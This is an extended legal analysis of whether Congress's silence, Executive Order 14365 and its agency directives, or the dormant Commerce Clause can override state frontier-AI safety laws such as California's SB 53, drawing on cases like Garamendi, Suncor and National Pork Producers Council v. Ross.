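Failed bills can matter when a court interprets a statute that Congress did pass. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA had no authority to regulate tobacco products as customarily marketed. Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, while the FDA said it lacked that authority, and had repeatedly rejected bills to grant it. The Court relied partly on those rejected bills, which helped show what the six laws meant.

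For AI, this kind of evidence would probably help the states. If a developer argued that an older law on communications or business practices already covers frontier safety, the dozens of later bills would suggest that members of Congress thought it did not.

### Foreign affairs

Courts are more willing to set aside state laws that interfere with foreign relations. AI developers could try to use those rulings against state AI laws, because the federal government often describes AI as a contest with China.

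In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president tighten or lift them as diplomacy required. The state law imposed a fixed penalty on some of the trade that Congress had left open, which weakened the president's bargaining position. The Court relied on the federal statute, not on congressional silence, so *Crosby* would help a developer challenge a state AI law only if Congress had passed a comparable statute on frontier AI.

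*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to SB 53. To help Holocaust survivors and their families collect unpaid claims, California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Meanwhile, the president had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favored voluntary settlement through funds and an international commission. None of the agreements expressly preempted state law. The Court nevertheless held, five to four, that California's law was preempted because it undermined the president's approach.

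The California insurance law in *Garamendi*, like SB 53, required companies to disclose information, so a developer could argue that even a transparency rule can be displaced. But the insurance law concerned events in Europe decades earlier and worked against a specific diplomatic settlement, while SB 53 addresses present dangers to people in California and applies to developers of any nationality. The Supreme Court also read *Garamendi* narrowly in *Medellin*, the 2008 case about Mexican nationals convicted in state courts, describing such decisions as limited to agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals.

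A developer would have a stronger argument for displacing a state law if the United States made a binding agreement with another country on how AI companies report dangerous capabilities, and the state required those companies to publish information the agreement kept confidential. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognized serious risks from frontier AI, is not such an agreement because it imposes no legal duties.

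*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) goes further than either of these. The Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law even though no treaty or statute conflicted with it. Oregon judges had used the law to examine whether communist governments respected property rights before letting people in those countries inherit. The Court held that this intruded on foreign affairs, which the Constitution entrusts to the federal government. The Court has not struck down another state law on that ground alone, but lower courts still apply this reasoning. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit relied on it to invalidate a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide.

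*Zschernig* is the nearest thing to preemption by silence, but it fits SB 53 poorly. California officials can enforce the act without judging any foreign government, and protecting residents from dangerous products is an ordinary state function. A state law that barred developers from serving customers in China would be much more vulnerable. An effect on international competition cannot be enough by itself to displace a state law, because state taxes, labor rules and electricity prices all affect how well American companies compete.

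### Suncor and harms that cross state lines

The Supreme Court is now considering whether some subjects are so inherently federal that state law cannot govern them even without a conflicting federal statute. The case began in 2018, when the city of Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued Suncor Energy and ExxonMobil under state law, including nuisance and trespass, for damage from climate change. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the outcome, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

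For much of the twentieth century, federal judges applied their own rules to pollution that crossed state lines, because applying either state's law seemed unfair to the other. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced those judge-made rules for greenhouse gas emissions. It left open whether people could sue under state law. The energy companies say people cannot, because the Constitution's structure makes interstate pollution a federal subject even if federal judges no longer have their own rules to apply.

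In May 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court let Boulder's lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the claims would succeed. Two justices dissented, partly because they thought the federal government's "primacy in foreign affairs" ruled out the claims about international emissions.

The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal. It also asked whether it had jurisdiction at this stage, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The Trump administration and 26 states support the companies, while Colorado, California and 17 other states support Boulder. The Court heard argument on October 5 and has not yet ruled. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, called the outcome an open question. Justice Alito is not taking part, so the other eight justices could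 split evenly, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place without setting a national precedent.

In *Isla Petroleum*, Scalia rejected the claim that a subject stays federal after the federal rules have ended, and the companies' argument resembles that claim. But he allowed that the Constitution itself can preempt state law, so the companies can win if they persuade the justices that it reserves this subject for the federal government.

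The consequences for AI depend more on the Court's reasoning than on who wins. If the Court relies on the Clean Air Act, or finds that it has no jurisdiction, the decision will have little bearing on AI, which has no comparable statute. A ruling for Boulder on the constitutional argument would make it hard to claim that AI is a federal subject merely because its harms spread across the country.

Developers would gain most from a broad holding that state law cannot govern harms with causes and effects in many states. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas, and someone in Florida uses it to shut down a hospital network in Ohio. The hospital would ordinarily sue under state law, but the company could cite *Suncor* to argue that only federal law applies. If the court agreed, the hospital might have no claim, because there are no federal rules on the subject.

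Even then, a court could limit the ruling to pollution. Federal rules have long governed pollution disputes between states, but states have always applied their own law to dangerous products sold within their borders. SB 53 would also be less likely to be displaced than the hospital's lawsuit, because it requires plans and reports rather than making a developer pay for harm in other states.

The companies also made a foreign affairs argument, because emissions and their effects cross national borders. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* points out that neither question before the Court expressly mentions this argument. It adds that the justices could still consider it, and that a ruling on it could reach well beyond climate cases. The firm expects a decision by mid-2027.

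### The state law already in force

Federal silence also leaves in place general state business laws that predate frontier-AI statutes. On November 12, 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, and the defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups sued in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

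The groups are asking for far more than SB 53 requires, and they face serious obstacles under state law. California's Unfair Competition Law generally lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. A judge may also doubt that a general law on business practices lets courts stop an entire industry's research.

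But the companies cannot defeat the suit just by arguing that Congress has chosen not to regulate frontier AI. Mercury Marine had a stronger version of that defense, because it could point to a federal safety act and an agency that had studied the exact device at issue, and it still lost. Striking down SB 53 would not end this kind of lawsuit either, because the groups' claims rest on older laws that apply to all kinds of businesses.

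## Can the president or a federal agency override state AI laws without Congress?

The federal agents who cut down Diane Monson's cannabis plants in 2002 were enforcing an act of Congress that made growing them a crime. President Trump had no comparable act to enforce when he signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, look for ways to withhold grants from states with such laws, and explore federal rules that might displace those laws.

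Bullock, who analyzed the order for the Institute for Law and AI, points out that it does not claim to preempt any state law and could not do so. If California sued a developer for ignoring its own published safety framework, the developer could not defend itself by citing the order. It would need to cite a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution.

Federal officials can sometimes change the law without a new act of Congress, but they need authority from an earlier act or from the Constitution. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III by its own order, using the attorney general's authority under the CSA to schedule drugs. No statute gives an agency similar authority over frontier models. Officials carrying out the AI order have therefore had to look for authority in laws on broadband, communications and deceptive business practices.

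### The administration's case for one national rule

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that its AI companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. He complained that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct outside the state. He wanted Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said his administration had to check the most onerous state laws until Congress did so.

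The complaint about compliance has some merit. The three frontier-AI statutes already set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and the differences could grow. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, quoted in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Frontier-AI statutes are a weak example of the problem, though. The three states copied most of their definitions from one another, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million, which excludes nearly every start-up. The complaint about bias doesn't fit them either, because SB 53 does not regulate the opinions or facts in a model's answers.

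Bullock doubts that a national standard was the main aim. He calls "federal framework" a euphemism that advocates of preemption use because voters like federal AI rules much more than they like stopping states from making their own. Most of the order's directives would remove or discourage state laws, and only two contemplate a federal rule to replace those laws.

An earlier draft of the order, leaked on November 19, 2025, explicitly criticized SB 53 and Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) gave a first analysis of the draft a day later. The draft dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, and blamed such laws on people who stir up fear to shape regulation to their own advantage.

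The order Trump signed still criticizes Colorado's law but mentions neither SB 53 nor catastrophic risk. Bullock thought this lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable." The change gave California no legal protection, because the order covers any state AI law that officials consider inconsistent with the president's policy.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

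Section 3 of the order required the attorney general to set up a group within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general did so on January 9, 2026, in the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The group's members come from the department's senior offices, its Civil Division, and the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme Court. They consult White House advisers about which state laws to challenge.

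The department needed no new authority for this, since the attorney general already represents the United States in court. It had sued Arizona over immigration, for example, and won most of that case in the Supreme Court in 2012, but there it could cite detailed federal immigration statutes.

The task force looks for state laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy of minimal regulation. A judge can't strike down a law for that inconsistency alone, because the Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* that federal officials' preferences do not preempt state law. The government still has to prove one of the legal grounds in the order: that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

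Bullock expected the task force to find few good cases because there were hardly any federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. A company facing high costs under a plainly preempted law could also have sued already on its own, and he knew of no such lawsuit against the best-known state AI laws when the order came out. He also thought frontier-AI statutes would probably survive a claim based on interstate commerce.

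A government lawsuit could still make a difference, since a developer that advertises its commitment to safety may not want to sue over a safety law. The department has since intervened in a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law.

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, according to *What's In A Name?* (the law firm Arnold & Porter, November 2026). The task force will lead AI prosecutions and absorb the unit that sues states, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force will also coordinate civil cases and serve as the department's main link to the White House's own AI task force.

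On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The guidance may influence how companies organize their safety work, because prosecutors often treat companies with sound compliance programs more leniently. But the guidance does not create a federal safety standard that could conflict with SB 53.

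### The list of "onerous" laws

Section 4 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws identifying the onerous ones. Commerce needs little legal authority to do this, because publishing a list does not change whether a state law is valid. The order cites a statute on the functions of the department's telecommunications agency.

Other parts of the order depend on the list. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) described it as a road map for the department's litigators. The list would also determine which states risk losing broadband money, and its publication would begin the timeline for a federal disclosure standard.

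At a minimum, Commerce had to identify state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs," which was the administration's objection to Colorado's law. It also had to identify laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. SB 53 could be listed as the second kind, since it makes companies publish safety plans and report incidents. A court would still have to decide whether those duties violate the Constitution, and it would owe no deference to Commerce's opinion.

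Commerce missed the March 11, 2026, deadline for publishing the list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in April that Commerce had neither published the list nor set the related funding rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found the same in June and noted that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce does not appear to have published the list since.

### Broadband money and other grants

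Section 5 threatens states' federal funding, and Bullock considers it the part of the order most likely to influence state legislatures. It would not preempt state laws, but a state might still decide that its AI law was not worth the money it stood to lose.

The most specific threat concerns the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of the fund will be available for purposes other than building networks. Trump told Commerce to make states with laws on the onerous list ineligible for that portion "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

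Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but an agency may impose only those Congress has authorized. Congress set a formula for dividing the broadband money among the states and did not mention their AI laws. The order asserts that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the AI services that rely on fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and a California requirement to publish a safety plan does seem unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable in the state's rural areas.

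States would still have trouble winning in court. The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets federal judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions, but Congress exempted decisions about this program from that act. In suits under the broadband statute itself, judges can reverse the agency only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state might avoid these limits by arguing that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock concludes that the outcome would be uncertain.

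The order also told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, which the agency has some freedom to award or refuse. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary. Agencies were to consider whether they could require states with disfavored AI laws, as a condition of a grant, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while receiving the money.

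If California signed such an agreement about SB 53 in exchange for a research grant, its attorney general would stop seeking penalties from developers, but the statute would remain valid. An employee fired for reporting a catastrophic danger could probably still sue the developer, because the whistleblower rules do not depend on the attorney general for enforcement.

A dispute over immigration shows how courts might treat these conditions. Trump ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers. After that order, the Department of Transportation began in 2025 to require states that took its grants to help enforce federal immigration law. In November a federal district judge in Rhode Island held the requirement unlawful because the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily,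 and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

States could make similar arguments about AI, though the special rules for broadband money would make a claim of arbitrary action harder to bring. The Rhode Island ruling does not bind other courts, and some grant statutes may give an agency enough discretion to refuse the money for almost any reason.

Congress would have been in a stronger legal position if it had imposed this funding condition itself. Under the final drafts of the 2025 moratorium, a state would have risked its broadband money only if it accepted a share of $500 million in new funding. Under the executive order, a state could lose money that Congress had already allocated to it, without accepting new funds or agreeing to new terms.

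The threat may work best on states that have no frontier-AI statute. Bullock notes, drawing on the 2025 moratorium debate, that smaller conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money more than California and New York do. A legislator in a poorer state might drop a frontier-AI bill to avoid a long funding dispute, even if the state would eventually win.

By June 2026 Commerce had not issued its notice about broadband funding, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. ABC News reported the same month that the White House had not indicated it would withhold money from any state over an AI law. Courts therefore had no AI funding condition to rule on.

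### A disclosure standard from the FCC

Section 6 is the part of the order aimed most directly at laws like SB 53. Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws.

A binding FCC rule can displace state law only if Congress has given the commission authority over the subject. The Supreme Court applied that principle to the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a dispute over how telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment. The Court explained that an agency "literally has no power to act," let alone preempt state law, until Congress gives it that power.

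The FCC would probably have to rely on the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services and, to some extent, information services. Bullock argues that existing precedents place AI systems in neither category. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, studied the question and thought the FCC "highly unlikely" to succeed. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had said only that the commission was "taking a look" at its authority.

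Recent Supreme Court decisions make a creative reading of the act even harder to defend. In 2024 the Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic and political significance. A national disclosure regime for AI developers would probably be such a matter.

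A different statute might support a federal reporting rule. The Biden administration tried to make frontier developers report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. That attempt was controversial, and Bullock knows of no comparable FCC power. Even a valid reporting rule would not necessarily preempt SB 53, because a company can usually report to both the federal government and California.

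The FCC could avoid the problem by drafting a standard for Congress to enact, or by publishing one that companies may choose to follow. SB 53 allows California to accept even a voluntary standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules.

The chairman's 90-day deadline does not begin until Commerce identifies the onerous laws, so the missing list has delayed this step too. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (May 2026) listed the FCC proceeding among the stalled parts of the order.

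### The FTC's deception theory

Section 7 required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that such a state law makes companies deceive their customers, which federal law forbids.

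Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants in a state that bans discrimination by AI systems, and it adjusts its rankings to comply. On the administration's theory, the adjustment misleads customers because they expect the most accurate ranking the software can produce. But the company could satisfy both laws by telling customers about the adjustment, so the laws would not conflict.

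The FTC missed its March deadline and published a proposed statement on July 1, 2026. In its notice, the FTC wrote that Colorado's law appeared to coerce companies into changing their models' outputs, and argued that federal law implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed and replaced its law in May.

*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) observes that this sentence commits the commission to very little. Any state law is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with valid federal law, and the FTC did not identify a state law that does. Since companies can obey both state and federal law by disclosing what they do, the FTC had to rely on obstacle preemption, the looser argument that a state law interferes with Congress's purposes. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when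 he was Virginia's solicitor general.

Moriarty also questions the claim that customers are deceived. The FTC reasoned that AI companies implicitly promise answers free of ideology when they advertise their products as tools for solving people's problems. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the commission rejected its staff's similarly broad argument that offering a product for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. If the FTC adopted the broad view, it could bring more cases against AI companies, which is an odd result for a policy meant to reduce regulation.

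The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia objected in a letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They argued that only Congress or the courts can determine that the FTC Act preempts a state law, and contrasted the act with the federal cigarette-labeling law, in which Congress expressly limited state rules. They also disputed that an unaltered model is neutral, since developers choose the training data and then adjust the model's behavior, for instance to keep it from helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

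EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued in separate comments that the FTC would exceed its authority and violate the First Amendment if it judged whether AI outputs are accurate enough.

The FTC took comments on its proposed policy statement until July 31 and does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final version could not preempt a state law by itself, because a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets its statute. A company could cite the statement in court, but judges would interpret the FTC Act for themselves.

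The theory would do little to weaken California's SB 53 in any case, which requires large developers to describe their safety practices and follow what they publish. A company that does this honestly deceives nobody, and the FTC could already sue one that lied to customers about its safety practices.

### The recommendation to Congress

Section 8 directed two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The Constitution lets the president recommend legislation, so he needs no statute to do this. The recommended law has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

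The advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order does not list frontier safety among these exceptions, though it allows for others. As Bullock notes, the exceptions limit only the recommendation, so the order would not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state's child-safety law. The White House has said it would not target laws that protect children, according to ABC News.

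The White House released its proposal in March 2026. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

Officials have since disagreed about what the federal government should do. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Within days, US Attorney General Todd Blanche had rejected new AI laws as unnecessary (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the White House's task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions."

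### The White House Accord

The administration took a different approach on September 29, 2026, when Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

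These commitments could change how the companies behave, perhaps more than SB 53 has. But a court cannot use them to strike down a state law. The Accord meets neither condition for preemption in *Murphy*, because Congress did not enact it and a voluntary promise gives a company no federal right to be free of state regulation.

Even if the Accord were binding, its December commitments would not conflict with the state laws. A company can hire an auditor to meet its commitments to the White House and also publish a safety framework to comply with California law. If the auditor meets Illinois's independence rules, it might also do the work that state will require from 2028.

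The Accord is an arrangement with American companies about how they run their businesses, which distinguishes it from the presidential agreements in *Garamendi*. A developer might compare the two because those agreements displaced California's disclosure law for insurers even though Congress had not approved them. But they were made with foreign governments to settle claims left over from a war, a matter on which presidents have long had some power of their own.

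If a company breaks its promises, the FTC might be able to sue it under the FTC Act for deceiving the public. Such a suit would not release anyone from duties under state law.

A federal contract could do more for a developer than the Accord can, because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with the contract's terms. But California's legislature created that exemption and could repeal it.

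## Does the Constitution itself bar state AI laws that burden interstate commerce?

Congress has passed no frontier-safety law for the Justice Department's task force to enforce, so the task force and the developers it hopes to help must look for a limit in the Constitution itself. Their main federalism argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. They would say that laws like SB 53 discriminate against interstate commerce, burden it too heavily, or control business in other states.

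*Raich* does not address this argument, because nobody in that case claimed that California was obstructing interstate trade. But the decision does make it hard to argue that only Congress may regulate interstate commerce. Congress's commerce power reaches even a home garden, so if states could not share it, they could regulate almost nothing that people grow, make or sell. Courts therefore let states regulate commerce and strike down only some of the resulting laws.

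### Discrimination, extraterritorial control and the Pike test

A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state competitors. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer interviewed in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, gives the example of New Jersey, which closed its landfills to other states' garbage. A law that clearly discriminates usually fails unless the state proves that the law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no neutral rule would achieve that purpose.

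An AI law would discriminate if, for instance, it required audits only of developers based in other states. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws it considers treats out-of-state developers differently. SB 53 puts the same duties on a company in San Francisco as on one in Seattle, and several of the largest developers are based in California.

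Courts have also struck down laws that control commerce wholly in other states. In 1935 the Supreme Court stopped New York from keeping out milk bought from farmers in other states for less than New York's minimum price. In 1989 it struck down a Connecticut law that made beer merchants affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. Lawyers call this limit the extraterritoriality principle.

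An even-handed law can still fail the Pike test, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, although the company could do the work more efficiently elsewhere. The Court said that courts should uphold an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose and only incidental effects on interstate commerce unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Judges may also consider whether the state could achieve its aim just as well with less effect on interstate trade.

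The word "clearly" favors the state. Mezzina thinks judges in practice look for warning signs, such as a severe burden or a far-fetched benefit. His example is an Iowa law that banned 65-foot trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their cargo to smaller trucks. Iowa said the ban made its roads safer, but the evidence did not show that 65-foot trailers were more dangerous than the 55-foot trailers the state allowed. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1981.

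### What Ross decided

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned Proposition 12, a measure California voters passed in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from a breeding pig or its offspring if the breeding pig had too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of complying falls on farmers elsewhere.

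Two farming groups sued. They conceded that the law treated California and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that it controlled farming in other states and failed the Pike test. A district court dismissed the case before trial, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed. On May 11, 2023, the Supreme Court affirmed 5–4.

All nine justices rejected the farmers' broadest theory, an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch explained that the earlier price cases involved states trying to take away outsiders' competitive advantages. He noted that virtually every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders, so the farmers' rule would threaten many laws that everyone accepts. He also wrote that courts should use "extreme caution" before striking down a law under an implied limit when Congress is free to act. A developer therefore can't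 defeat SB 53 just by showing that it changes how people work in Texas.

The justices split on two questions about the Pike test. One was whether judges could weigh California's moral and health interests against farmers' costs. The other was whether the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a challenger must do before a court does any weighing.

| Justices | Could judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
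|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

Six justices kept the Pike test for even-handed laws, and five thought the farmers had alleged a substantial burden. The farmers still lost because only four justices took both positions.

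In a passage that Howe quotes, Gorsuch compared the weighing to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy." He thought voters and legislators should make such choices. In considering the burden, he reasoned that a farmer could change the whole farm, set aside some pigs for California, or stop selling there. A law that only disrupts some companies' preferred "methods of operation" does not substantially burden interstate commerce.

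Lower courts must now decide how to treat a view that four justices held and five rejected. When no reasoning has majority support, lower courts generally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. Mezzina says this rule gives states an argument that the four-justice view controls. If courts accept that argument, many challenges to AI laws will end before anyone gathers evidence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) goes further, predicting that challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court weighs a law's burden on commerce against its benefits. That prediction may be too strict, since the majority said it was leaving the "courtroom door open" to challenges based on nondiscriminatory burdens. The paper also notes that the justices did not say how courts should treat conflicting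 demands from several states.

### Minnesota's drug-price law

*Ross* left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes a 2025 Minnesota case as one of the first major appeals court rulings on such a challenge since *Ross*.

Minnesota had prohibited drug makers from imposing excessive price increases on generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. Drug makers usually sell to national wholesalers, who resell to pharmacies. None of the makers in the trade group that sued was a Minnesota company, nor were the three largest wholesalers. The state conceded that its law would penalize a Colorado manufacturer for charging a New Jersey distributor too much if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

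In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the Eighth Circuit held on June 12 that Minnesota's drug price law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause, and kept a preliminary injunction in place. The court read *Ross* to preserve the older rule that a state may not control prices in other states, under which a challenger did not have to show discrimination. It denied a rehearing on August 1 (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). The two sides then agreed to end the dispute, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered final judgment in November (*Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, 2025).

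The Fourth Circuit struck down a similar Maryland law in 2018, but a federal judge in Illinois refused in 2025 to block that state's version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*.

The Minnesota ruling is of limited use against SB 53, which does not set prices, and the Eighth Circuit does not cover California, New York or Illinois. But its reasoning could matter if a state tried to regulate something a developer does entirely elsewhere solely because the model later reached the state. That would be much like what Minnesota did to the Colorado manufacturer.

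Developers could also rely on other parts of the Constitution. William Jay, another lawyer interviewed by a16z, points to the Due Process Clause, which bars a state from punishing conduct to which it has no valid connection. According to the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat*, Justice Kavanaugh warned in *Ross* that California's law could become a "blueprint for other States" and named three more clauses that deserve examination. These cover import taxes, the rights of citizens of other states, and respect for other states' laws and judgments. No other justice joined his opinion.

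### The case against state AI laws

The most detailed argument that state AI laws go too far comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups and so gains financially if they face fewer rules. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) set out the firm's position in early September 2025, before SB 53 became law and while New York's RAISE Act still had its original text.

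They argue that the costs of such laws fall mostly outside the state and hit small companies hardest. A start-up may have no general counsel, let alone a compliance team. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. They also doubt the benefits, because a malicious developer could complete every required document and still release a harmful product.

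Some argue that AI developers lack the choices the pork farmers had. They say a developer can't reliably keep a model out of New York if other companies build products on it, and can't raise the price of a free chatbot to cover its costs. They add that a developer can't split its paperwork by state, because an assessment of a model's dangers covers the whole model.

The laws that legislators eventually passed weaken much of this argument. Their heaviest duties apply to almost no start-ups. Perault and Ramaswamy also worried that New York could block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the state's rewritten act leaves that judgment to the company. A developer can publish one safety framework for every state.

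Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, the American Innovators Network, is more cautious. The firm thinks states have fairly secure authority to regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. It expects a Pike claim to be strongest against a law that companies can't avoid by leaving the state or making a separate product for it. The claim would also be stronger if the challenger couldn't pass its costs on to customers, or if people in other states paid more than residents did.

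The memo's example is a state that regulates any AI tool "used" there, even if the developer never offered it to anyone in the state. Open-source developers could face this problem, because anyone can copy and share a model once its weights are public. But a court might treat the decision to give a model away as a method of operation, which *Ross* suggests the Constitution does not protect.

Both the memo and the a16z article attribute the finding of no substantial burden in *Ross* to the Court, although only four justices joined it. The mistake understates their side's prospects, because five justices were willing to treat an alleged 9.2 percent rise in production costs, worth $290 million to $348 million across the industry, as part of a plausible claim.

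The law scholar Kevin Frazier writes in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that a farmer can build a second pen to meet California's pork rules, but training a second frontier model is "a billion dollar undertaking." He argues that no lab could afford 50 training runs, each lasting months, to satisfy 50 legislatures, so a lab would train one model to meet the strictest state's demands, and people everywhere would have to use it. He would let states regulate how people use AI and leave regulation of its development to Congress.

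This argument has support in older cases. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. Congress had considered the subject and passed nothing. Freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125 cars, so railroads had to break up long trains before Arizona and reassemble them afterward. The Court held that any regulation of train length had to be national. Frontier models present a similar problem because their owners can't cheaply rebuild them for each state.

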